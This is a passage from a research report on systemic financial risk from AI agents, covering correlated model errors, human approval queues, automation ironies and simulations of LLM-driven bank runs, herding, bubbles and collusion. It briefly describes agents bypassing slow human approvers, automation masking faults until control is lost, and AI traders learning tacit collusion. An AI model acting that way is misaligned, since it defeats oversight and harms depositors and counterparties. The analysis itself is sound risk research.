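So the value of 0.2 used earlier was on the low side. In Chen's comparison of models of similar quality, using different models instead of one lowered r from 0.80 to 0.42. But the standard deviation depends on the square root of r, so it would fall only from 8.9 to 6.5 points. Choosing models from different companies helped surprisingly little. On the easier tests, r was 0.46 for models from different companies and 0.53 for models from the same company. On the hard questions, it was 0.38 and 0.40.

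The last column probably overstates the danger for errors as rare as 1%. Chen's models failed much more often than that, and the same degree of similarity usually produces a lower correlation when errors are rare. His paper is also a preprint by a single author at a company. But its correlations are in line with other work. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a test of 17 models that answer questions about images, r averaged 0.53 between models from different families and 0.67 between models from the same family.

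Human errors are correlated too, so the correlation between models has to be compared with the correlation between people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures do not fit the formula exactly, because they take into account the size of errors and not just whether one occurred. As a rough guide, if r were 0.2 for people and 0.8 for models, the models would have to make about a quarter as many errors as people to keep the variance the same.

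*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the random variation in a model's answers from the errors that models share, using questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Repeated answers from one model to the same question varied almost independently, but the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 across questions by the more robust measures. Averaging repeated answers therefore removes the random part of a model's error but leaves the part that comes from the question, much of which other models share.

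*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a clear exception. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of eight other models averaged 0.90. Leading models can therefore be independent of each other, but a bank could not infer this from the suppliers' names.

Models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. This matters in a market because opposite errors can cancel out. If half the agents buy by mistake and half sell, prices may hardly move. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their joint mistakes, although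 the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Shared mistakes also weaken the remedy of letting several models vote. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, and the models that were wrong mostly gave the same wrong answer.

Some of this agreement comes from bad tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and some of the most unanimous "errors" were faults in the test. Such faults are unlikely to explain most of the correlation. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answer key as doubtful, and dropping those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

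Better models may not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the variance formula, if p halves from 2% to 1% while r doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the average number of failures halves but the standard deviation stays at about 6.3 points.

Models may all fail together more often than the pairwise figures imply. All 67 models in Chen's study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to pairs of models predicted about 2%. The form of the task made a large difference. When Chen gave models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. All of them failed on ten of the same questions when they had to write their own answers. These counts are small, but a payment agent's work is closer to writing an answer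 than to picking one from a list.

### What could raise or lower r in practice

All these measurements come from models answering the same question. Companies mostly give their agents different invoices from different suppliers, so a weakness that all the agents share does damage at different times. This alone should keep r among treasury agents well below the figures in the table on most nights. The measured values become relevant when many agents receive the same input, such as a new invoice layout from a widely used billing system or an alarming report about a bank.

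Companies also give their agents different instructions, but the evidence suggests that this helps only a little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, differences between test runs, some of which used different prompts, accounted for at most 11% of the variance in errors in the six models concerned. Kim and colleagues also cite Wu and co-authors (2024), who found that changing the prompts and sampling settings did not fix the lack of variety in a single model's output.

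Different data and tools could do more. An agent that looks up each bill in the company's order records can catch a duplicate even if its model misreads the reminder. Risk limits can then stop some of the model's remaining mistakes from becoming payments. The same error could cause up to 500 wrong payments an hour at one company, but only 50 at another with a lower limit. However, if many companies keep the default settings of the same treasury software, their tools and limits will be alike too. How far differences in data, tools and limits reduce r is unknown, because the tests above compare models, not complete agents with their own records and limits.

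None of these differences protects against an outage at a shared supplier. Gong treats the variety of models and data and the concentration of infrastructure as separate influences on systemic risk, and the arithmetic supports this. In the second population described earlier, eight agents in 1,000 fail independently on an ordinary night, and all the agents fail together on one night in 500. If supplier outages cause those shared failures, the outages alone produce an r of 0.2, even though the agents' own mistakes are unrelated.

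An outage stops the agents, so companies miss payments instead of sending wrong ones. A backup model from another supplier can take over if it does not run on the same failed cloud. A faulty model update also reaches every customer at once, but it could be worse than an outage because the agents keep making payments.

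## Theory: why a mixture of AI and human control could be unstable

Shared faults do the most damage when every firm has automated everything, so they alone cannot make partial automation the most dangerous state. The strong reading of the hypothesis therefore requires a danger that arises because people and AI agents depend on each other, and that would disappear if either ran the whole system alone. Brunnermeier's adverse scenario is the fullest account of such a danger, although he thinks AI will probably do finance more good than harm.

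### Traders who cannot read the market

Brunnermeier starts from asymmetric information, where a seller, for example, knows more than a buyer but both describe the world in the same terms. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise, but each knows what the other means. Asymmetric understanding is a larger gap, because even people's best available picture of the AI agents is systematically wrong. The agents could predict people better than people can predict them, because their models learn from an enormous record of what people have written about themselves, while people often cannot translate a model's decision rule into human terms.

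Opacity alone is not enough to cause instability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it works, and this did little harm because the drug's effects were stable. An AI agent can adapt to whoever is trading against it, which makes its past behaviour a weaker guide to its future behaviour. Brunnermeier's main example of asymmetric understanding comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. They later worked out its logic, which shows that asymmetric understanding can be temporary.

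Human traders could be less willing to buy when prices fall if they don't know why AI agents are selling. Suppose a bond that a trader values at 100 falls to 96 with no news. If she believes that a fund is selling because it needs cash, she buys and expects to make 4 when the price recovers. If AI agents are selling, she may not know whether they need cash or have found a reason why the bond is worth only 92. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, she values the bond at 96 on average and has no reason to buy. Even a trader who is sure the price will recover may stay out if her employer judges her results monthly, because the price could fall to 90 first. Brunnermeier concludes that human traders would absorb fewer shocks and might start to amplify them.

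This danger comes partly from the mixture. In an all-human market she could make a better guess about the sellers, and in an all-AI market nobody would rely on her to buy. But other AI agents might step in. Rajan, in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether AI could go on buying when people panic. Danielsson regards an AI that decides to stay in a falling market as a stabilising force. Brunnermeier's argument explains why people would withdraw, but how far prices fall also depends on what the AI agents do.

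Danielsson describes a danger more specific to the mixture of AI and human control. Official rescues move at human speed, so a private AI that expects no help in time is more likely to run. For example, a company's agent might have an uninsured deposit in a shaky bank. If moving the money costs 0.1% of the deposit and a failure would cost 20%, the agent should move it when it estimates more than a 0.5% chance that the bank will fail before help arrives. A central bank that needs two days to arrange a loan might keep the chance below that level if runs take a week, but is unlikely to if they take an afternoon. Either slower depositors or a faster central bank would remove the problem.

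### How the gap could widen

The central quantity in Brunnermeier's account of the transition is the gap between what AI understands and what society understands. By the latter he means everything that people can rely on through experts and institutions they have good reason to trust. Two loops widen the gap:

- **The learning loop.** Firms delegate more work to AI, their use of it teaches the AI companies more, the models improve, and firms delegate still more.
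- **The complexity loop.** Many opaque agents interact, the market becomes harder for people to follow, and people hand over more decisions because they cannot follow it.

The complexity loop could run even if the models stopped improving.

In a slow transition, society's understanding follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then recovering as people learn and build new institutions. In a fast transition, the dip is deeper and may reach a tipping point. Regulators then understand too little to restrain the next generation of AI, so the gap between AI and society's understanding of it widens further and regulators lose more control. Faster learning by society would also contain the gap, so Brunnermeier does not conclude that innovation must slow down.

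He illustrates all this with drawn curves. Saphir, reporting on the talk, noted that the paper had few of the equations usual at Jackson Hole. A simple equation can reproduce the behaviour, though. Let G be the gap, s the yearly advance of AI, L the amount society could learn in a year if there were no gap, and b the learning it loses for each point of gap. Then

yearly change in G = s − (L − b × G).

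The gap shrinks if it is below a tipping point of (L − s)/b and grows without limit if it is above it. With L = 10, b = 0.2 and s = 6, the tipping point is 20, so a gap of 15 closes. If s rises to 8, the tipping point falls to 10 and the same gap widens. A faster transition therefore adds to the gap and lowers the tipping point. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured these quantities in finance. Brunnermeier lists a measure of the gap among the tasks for future research.

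*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a tipping point of this general kind in a formal model, though not one of finance. In the model, accurate advice from AI agents improves people's current decisions but weakens their incentive to learn, and everyone's learning adds to a shared stock of knowledge. If people cut their effort readily enough and the advice passes a threshold of accuracy, that stock eventually vanishes. A summary from MIT draws a policy from this result: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

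In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has identical cohorts and no overlapping generations, and argues that adding an older generation would change its results on stability. In a bank, that generation would be the senior staff who learned the work before the bank adopted AI agents. They could delay a collapse, but only while they stay and have juniors to teach.

### The approval queue

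Brunnermeier sees a dilemma in how often firms should require people to approve what agents do. If firms require approval too rarely, agents act unchecked when it matters most. If they require it too often, reviewers start to approve everything without checking it, which he calls "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

If a bank's agents prepare 200,000 payments a day and flag 1% for approval, people must review 2,000 cases. Ten reviewers who spend three minutes on each can clear 1,600 in an eight-hour day, so they fall 400 short even in normal times. Three more reviewers would cover the shortfall.

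Now suppose that stress in the markets lifts the flagged share to 3%, or 6,000 cases. The ten reviewers have three options:

- hold the 4,400 payments they cannot reach;
- release those 4,400 unchecked;
- decide all 6,000 in an average of 48 seconds each.

Holding payments may leave the recipients without money they need for their own payments, although it looks like the safest option. Danielsson points out that in a crisis, other firms may take a missing payment to mean that the bank is insolvent, even if only its systems have failed. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent kept waiting could also judge the human unreliable and use a quicker substitute, such as a stored record of past behaviour. This is conjecture, and a bank could prevent this substitution by strictly limiting what its agents may do.

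Rushing through all 6,000 flagged payments may catch more errors than carefully reviewing 1,600 picked at random. Suppose 2% of the flagged payments, or 120, are wrong, and a three-minute review catches 90% of errors. Careful review of the random 1,600 would then catch about 29 of the 120. Rushing would catch more if reviewers spot at least a quarter of the errors in 48 seconds per payment. But if the bank can rank its flagged payments well by risk, careful review of the riskiest 1,600 could easily catch more than either approach.

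The bank could also hire enough reviewers for the bad days. At three minutes a case, it would need 38, and 25 of them would have nothing to review in normal times. Borrowing staff from other banks would help if each bank's bad days came at different times, but a common shock fills all the queues at once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that computing power keeps cutting the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of checking it can fall.

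Brunnermeier's deeper objection is that a reviewer has to understand an action to approve it properly. If nobody can explain why an agent proposes an action, the person who authorises it is approving blindly. Her signature makes her liable without restoring human control. This applies much more to trading than to paying bills. A reviewer can usually check an invoice against an order in three minutes, but an agent's proposal to sell a bond may rest on a pattern that she could not assess in three hours.

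### Operators who lose the skill they are kept for

Extra reviewers and time do not help much if the reviewers have forgotten how to do the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of monitoring, even though a failing process usually takes more skill to control than a normal one.

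An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called to an emergency does not have that time. A treasurer who has to stop the payment agent at half past midnight would not know which suppliers it had already paid, which payments were urgent or how much cash the company needed by morning.

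Constant human monitoring is hard to rely on. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also a logical difficulty when a firm installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and proposed that people judge only whether the computer's decisions are broadly acceptable.

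Good automation can also hide a fault by correcting its early symptoms until the process is beyond control. For example, if duplicate payments drained a company's account, a treasury agent with access to a credit line might borrow to top it up, and the balance would look normal until the credit ran out.

These problems may get worse over time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a similar "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the junior work that experts used to learn from. Brunnermeier adds that society stops maintaining the old technology. Satellite navigation has made paper maps hard to buy, and digital payments are crowding out the cash machines and cash transport that people would need to fall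 back on cash. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked.

In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found the same ironies in three fields that depend heavily on technology, although they relied on published cases and could not determine how common the problems were. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve an agent's requests without paying close attention, and they argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need for oversight. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns writing and programming. A payment reviewer who checks bills all day may keep more of her skill than a programmer who has stopped writing code.

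The studies Bainbridge cites also differ on whether combining people and machines worsens performance. In one, computer assistance reduced performance because operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. In another, people did better by hand on a simple control task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, where the workload was high enough to make the help worthwhile.

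Her remedies were practice and, for some failures, more automation. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or train on simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Operators of the most successful systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. This last position is close to the strong reading of the hypothesis.

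### Does the danger have to peak in the middle?

These mechanisms could all be real without making a mixture of AI and human control more dangerous than full human control or full automation. A simple formula shows what else has to be true for the mixture to be the most dangerous. The formula is an illustration made for this report, not a published model, and it is not based on data.

Let a be the share of decisions that AI makes, from 0 to 1. Suppose the risk of a mismatch between people and machines is a(1 − a). It is zero when either side decides everything and highest when each decides half. Suppose the risk of a common failure among the machines is c × a², which rises all the way to full automation. The total is

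risk = a(1 − a) + c × a².

If c is below one half, total risk peaks at a = 1 / (2(1 − c)), before full automation. If c is one half or more, risk rises until AI makes every decision.

| c | Share automated at the peak | Risk at the peak | Risk at full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

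At c = 0.2, finishing the transition would cut the risk by about a third from its peak. At c = 0.4 it would hardly change the risk, and at c = 0.8 it would raise the risk. The same two mechanisms operate in all three cases.

The value of c is below one half exactly when a mixed pair of connected decisions, one made by a person and the other by AI, is more dangerous than a pair made by AI alone. For two connected decisions picked at random, such as a payment and its approval, the chance of a mixed pair is 2a(1 − a) and the chance of an all-AI pair is a². If a mixed pair carries danger m and an all-AI pair carries danger k, the total risk is 2m × a(1 − a) + k × a². Dividing by 2m gives the formula above with c = k/(2m), which is below one half exactly when m is greater than k.

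The formula also assumes that people working without AI pose no risk, which is false. If an all-human pair carries danger h, the danger peaks in the middle only if m is larger than both h and k. The strong reading therefore depends on how m, h and k compare, and no one has measured them for payments, trading or credit.

A published model makes the opposite assumption. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as

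chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm at the given level of automation × average severity.

In one model, automation is assumed to leave the chance of a failure unchanged and expected to raise the chance of harm, so expected loss does not peak at an intermediate level of automation. The automation score is the highest of three ratings: how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly its failures are detected. A bank whose staff approve every payment but take a day to notice a fault would therefore score as highly automated. In this model, a mixture of AI and human control with poor checks can be as bad as full automation, but never worse. For the mixture to be worse, human involvement would itself have to cause harm, for example if reviewers held up thousands of good payments or unpractised staff took over in an emergency and made mistakes.

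A formula with automation as its only variable also leaves out how much control people have. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) sets out the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that designers can often provide a lot of both. Two banks that each automate 80% of their payments would have the same *a*, but their risks would be quite different if one had practised staff and an agent that keeps clear records, and the other had neither.

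### The case for the mixture

People may be most useful as reviewers because their mistakes differ from the machines'. Suppose an agent misreads a new invoice layout and wrongly prepares 100 payments. A second agent built on the same model might misread it the same way and catch only 20 of them. A tired human reviewer who catches 50 would do much better, even if the second agent beat her on most other tests. Similarly, Brunnermeier argues that a hundred near-identical AI checkers are little more useful than one. Danielsson regards people as more varied than AI and hence more stabilising. If they are right, an all-AI pair may well be more dangerous than a mixed one, and risk would keep rising with automation until no human was left in the process.

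Reviewers do not have to read every payment to find a shared fault. If a fault affects 10% of payments, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one bad payment. Ten reviewers could check that sample in nine minutes. At 200,000 payments spread over a day, about 1,250 would go out in that time, 125 of them wrong. If nobody looked until the next day, 20,000 wrong payments would go out. The number of payments reviewers can approve individually is therefore a poor guide to how well they can detect a widespread fault. But sampling only works if it covers all payments, including those the system did not flag, and if the reviewers are at work, recognise the error and have the power to stop similar payments.

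Rajan questions whether AI agents are so different from people. Human traders can also be hard to explain and pursue their own ends. Finance handles this opacity with capital, collateral and margins (deposits that traders post against losses), none of which requires knowing how a trader thinks. He also doubts that people will compete against AI, since both sides of a trade will probably have people using AI. A trader with good tools might understand the falling bond better than she would have without them.

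Rajan suspects that the greatest danger is AI systems acting alike, though he doubts how alike they are. He asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. This is weak evidence, because models can write different poems and still misread the same invoice. The correlated errors that Chen and Kim and colleagues measured are more direct evidence, and they support Rajan's suspicion more than his doubts. Such a danger would be greatest at full automation.

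A gradual transition also gives people time to learn. Brunnermeier acknowledges that Go players became better and more original after AlphaGo's victory. Theory offers some support for going slowly. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that pools knowledge. Some ways of training it reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions, but only if it updates slowly enough. In finance, a bank could give its agents small payments first, find out how they fail, and raise their limits as its staff learn to recognise the faults.

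If partial automation is more dangerous than the stages before and after it, a slower transition exposes finance to that danger for longer. A fifteen-year transition would carry less total risk than a five-year one only if its average yearly risk were less than a third as high. Learning from mistakes might reduce risk that much in payments, where mistakes come to light within days. That would be much harder in lending, where a bad decision can take years to show and the staff who could have recognised it may have retired by then.

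## Simulations: do AI agents run, herd or collude?

In the most recent of several simulations, language models playing depositors caused a solvent bank to fail in 27 of 35 runs. In an older experiment, language models imitated other traders less than finance professionals did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because running on a bank and copying a trader are different decisions. Most of the simulations contain only AI agents, so they are better evidence about markets full of similar agents than about markets that mix agents and people.

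### A bank run among language models

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put seven language models into three simulated financial situations, a set-up they call FRAIL. In the bank run, 15 agents hold 15 units of deposits in total. In each of up to twelve rounds, an agent can keep its deposit in the bank or withdraw all of it. A withdrawal pays 1.000 per unit, while a deposit left until the end pays 1.114 per unit, provided the bank can pay everyone.

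The bank starts with 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 at maturity but only 0.85 if the bank sells early. If everyone stays, the bank ends up with 18.2 and owes 16.7, so it is solvent.

Suppose each agent has exactly one unit and nine leave. The bank pays out its cash and sells 9.26 units of assets to raise the rest. Its remaining assets will be worth 6.57 at maturity, but it owes the six remaining depositors 6.68. It therefore fails, and the six get 0.82 each from a quick sale. If only eight had left, the bank would have survived.

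| | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 1.114 | 1.000 |
| Bank fails after nine leave | 0.82 | 1.000 |

With these payoffs, staying is better only if the bank has more than about a 61% chance of surviving. As in any deposit run, the right choice therefore depends on what the others do.

The other two situations have a similar structure. In debt rollover, a borrower owes money to eight lenders whose loans come due two at a time, while most of its assets pay out later. Each lender can renew its loan or demand repayment. In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14 units, and they get their money back if the project never starts.

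Fu and colleagues ran each situation five times per model. All the agents in a run used the same model and could not communicate. The table gives the number of failures in five runs.

| Model | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 4 | 4 | 2 |
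| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All models | 77% | 83% | 23% |

No model's agents were consistently calm or nervous. DeepSeek's agents never caused the bank to fail but bankrupted the borrower every time. DeepSeek ran on a low reasoning setting because it often failed to finish reasoning at its usual one, so its results with the bank may not carry over to normal use. With only five runs, a model that failed every time could still have a true failure rate as low as 57%, based on the 95% confidence interval.

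The debt figure depends heavily on how weak the borrower is. Under the game's rules, the borrower defaults in the first round if the first two of its eight lenders are cautious enough to demand repayment. To pay them, it has to sell assets at 70% of their value, which leaves it with 6.87 units against 6.89 owed.

The bank is sturdier, but the way withdrawals are decided makes a run more likely. Each agent reports a probability of withdrawing, and a program uses it to draw the outcome at random. Even small probabilities add up over twelve rounds. If every agent reported 7% each time, about 58% of the deposits would have left by the end, just enough to make the bank fail. Small probabilities cannot explain all the failures, though, because the average reported probability rose towards 53%.

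The instructions also include the sentence "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk". This is reasonable advice about real banks, but it directs the agents to the signal that turns a few withdrawals into a run. Running the simulation without that sentence would show how much it contributes to runs.

Fu and colleagues chose numbers that made failure possible but avoidable, so the 77% figure is not a forecast for real banks. But the bank's small safety margin doesn't fully explain the failures. They retested four of the models with a bank that had more cash and better assets. By the same arithmetic as above, this bank could have survived losing about 11.5 of its 15 units, yet it failed in 17 of 20 runs.

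The experiment had no human comparison group. People might have run just as often, so the results don't show that handing deposits to AI agents makes a run more likely.

### Promises that stopped the runs

Fu and colleagues then give the agents three ways to commit to staying, and the simulation enforces every commitment. Under paid promises, the bank offers a bonus to depositors who agree not to leave. Under an unpaid agreement, the bank asks depositors to commit without a bonus, and they can leave after one round's notice. In a coalition, depositors organise themselves, see how much the other members have locked in, and can leave only after a longer notice period.

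All three reduced failures, as these rates over 35 runs show:

| | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

The coalition worked partly because of how much its members locked in. The bank can survive withdrawals of up to 8.48 units, so once depositors have locked in the other 6.52, no run by the rest can make it insolvent. Coalition members locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round, almost enough to rule out insolvency from a run. Agents outside the coalition were also less likely to withdraw, with a reported withdrawal probability near 20%.

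Paying for promises worked less well because each bonus adds to what the bank owes and lowers the number of withdrawals it can survive. The bank offered bonuses sparingly and secured 8.9 units of commitments on average, compared with 11.9 in the coalition. In crowdfunding, paid promises got the most projects started, but the projects started no sooner than they did without paid promises.

Across the experiments, 82% of simulations succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Some of this gap arises because the low group includes the simulations without any commitments, which mostly failed. But among bank-run simulations where commitments were possible, success still rose from 58% in the group with the least early commitment to 91% in the group with the most.

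Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. All nine bank failures under the coalition came from the two OpenAI models among the seven tested. This would be worrying if it held generally, because many financial firms use OpenAI's models. But GPT-5.6 Terra's coalitions failed in all five standard runs and then succeeded in three out of five with a weaker bank, which should have been harder. Chance evidently plays a large part in samples this small.

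The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the promises. Agents that could commit had more recent information too, because they learned of offers and commitments before deciding whether to withdraw, while agents in the basic game saw only the previous round. Fu and colleagues suggest a control that gives all agents equally timely information, but they have not run it.

### Why trial and error leads to runs

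How an agent learns can also determine whether it runs. Anand and colleagues simulated a mutual fund whose investors can redeem early for a smaller, certain payment or stay for a possibly larger one. As at the bank, early withdrawals force the fund to make costly asset sales at the expense of the investors who stay. The researchers compared language models with Q-learning agents, which start with no understanding of the fund and learn from the rewards their actions bring.

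A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. In a simple version, it updates the estimate after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff received − old estimate),

where α, the learning rate, sets how much weight the latest result gets. Suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.6 three times out of four and nothing the fourth time. Staying is worth 1.2 on average. An agent with α = 0.2 that has correctly learned this figure then has one bad round, and its estimate falls to 1.2 + 0.2 × (0 − 1.2) = 0.96. Since this is less than 1, it starts to redeem. From then on it rarely stays, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate.

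The mistake can spread without any communication, because each agent that redeems makes staying less profitable for the others, which then learn to redeem too. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, said the Q-learning agents redeemed too early because of occasional zero payoffs. She was surprised by how badly they did under uncertainty, which in theory should have made no difference. Adjusting how such agents learn from rare outcomes could reduce the problem.

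A language model can work out the 1.2 from a description of the fund, without going through the bad round. It then has to predict what the other investors will do, and different agents make different predictions even in the same situation. The language models therefore came closer to what theory recommends but did not act in unison. Kazinnik called them the safer choice for anyone who cares mainly about stability.

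FRAIL shows that this advantage is limited. Anand and colleagues measured how many investors redeemed without good reason, whereas Fu and colleagues recorded whether the bank survived. A group in which 60% leave and 40% stay counts as varied by the first measure, but it would bring down FRAIL's bank, which fails once withdrawals pass 57% of deposits. The FRAIL agents also decided repeatedly and saw each round's withdrawals, so early withdrawals could prompt later ones. Neither study shows that language models are less prone to runs than people are.

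### Traders that ignore the crowd

One experiment does have a human comparison group. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave language models a laboratory test that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders buy and sell an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier trades. Herding here means trading with the majority regardless of one's own signal.

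The AI version also used 32 agents per model, in four sessions of eight rounds. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all much older than those in FRAIL.

In the first version of the test, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so herding never pays. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions and the language models never did. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly and herding sometimes pays. The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions. The models again never did, although herding would have paid in 37% of their decisions. The human figures are partly Hansen and Lee's estimates, because the original study did not break its results down this way.

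The models acted independently mostly because they failed to use available information. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at about 62. An agent ignored those trades and valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it planned to follow its signal. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, both above the price, so the agent should have bought either way.

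When Hansen and Lee told the models in which situations herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version. The models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would therefore have good reason to train its agents to be less independent, although no real firm knows for certain when herding will be profitable.

In a further simulation, prices usually approached the true value faster when every trader maximised expected profit, even when that meant herding, than when everyone followed their own signal. Occasionally, though, the first few signals were wrong and herding kept the price away from the true value.

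The experiment also produced an example of correlated failure. Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and stated this clearly in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms had used the older model, all their agents would have bought on bad news and sold on good news, even without copying one another.

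### Markets with a mixture of traders

Hansen and Lee also simulated a market in which half the traders behave like the professionals and half like the AI agents. This is a more direct test of the strong reading of the hypothesis, which predicts that the mixture will do worse than either group alone. That did not happen in the version where herding is never profitable. Prices approached the true value quickly with AI agents alone and with the mixture, and more slowly with professionals alone.

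This is only weak evidence against the strong reading, because the simulation kept each group's behaviour fixed and so could not show dangers that arise when behaviour changes. Brunnermeier expects human traders to stop buying when they no longer understand the market, but the simulated human traders could not do this. The AI agents could not learn to exploit the humans either.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, allowed for reactions, but between different AI models and not between AI and people. Six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 periods and earn more the closer they get. Their forecasts also determine the price:

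price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05.

The 3 is the asset's average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the price the dividends justify. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98. Optimism is therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and an agent that forecasts 60 while the others forecast 100 earns nothing.

Saxena and colleagues first tested 15 models one at a time, with all six agents using the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

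- Four models, including o3 and o3-mini, produced a bubble in every run, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs.
- Three models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60.
- The other seven produced no bubbles, but their prices or forecasts still departed from the theory.

Human participants in the original experiment had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

The researchers then put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in about half the runs. If the other four had kept forecasting 60, the two could not have pushed the price above 358 even by forecasting the maximum of 1,000. Prices rose well above that, so the other four must have raised their forecasts too. In 12% of runs, the bubble started only after 25 fairly quiet periods.

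This complicates the case for using many different models. A market of only Gemini 3 Flash agents was perfectly stable, while one of only o3-mini agents always had a bubble. Mixing models made neither outcome certain. It also made the result harder to predict, because testing each model alone did not show how the models would behave together.

A further test showed how a normally stable model can join a bubble. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five agents using Qwen3-14B, a model prone to bubbles. Gemini began by forecasting 60, but this earned little, so it switched to predicting the other agents' forecasts. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made prices more volatile. GPT-5 Mini in the same position switched more cautiously, earned 320 points and reduced the price swings. Gemini's success resembles Brunnermeier's asymmetric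 understanding, with weaker models in place of people.

### Learning to collude

AI traders can also collude to profit at other people's expense. Hansen and Lee cite a paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, on trading algorithms that learn to collude without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. The algorithms make no agreement, but they learn that they earn more by trading with restraint.

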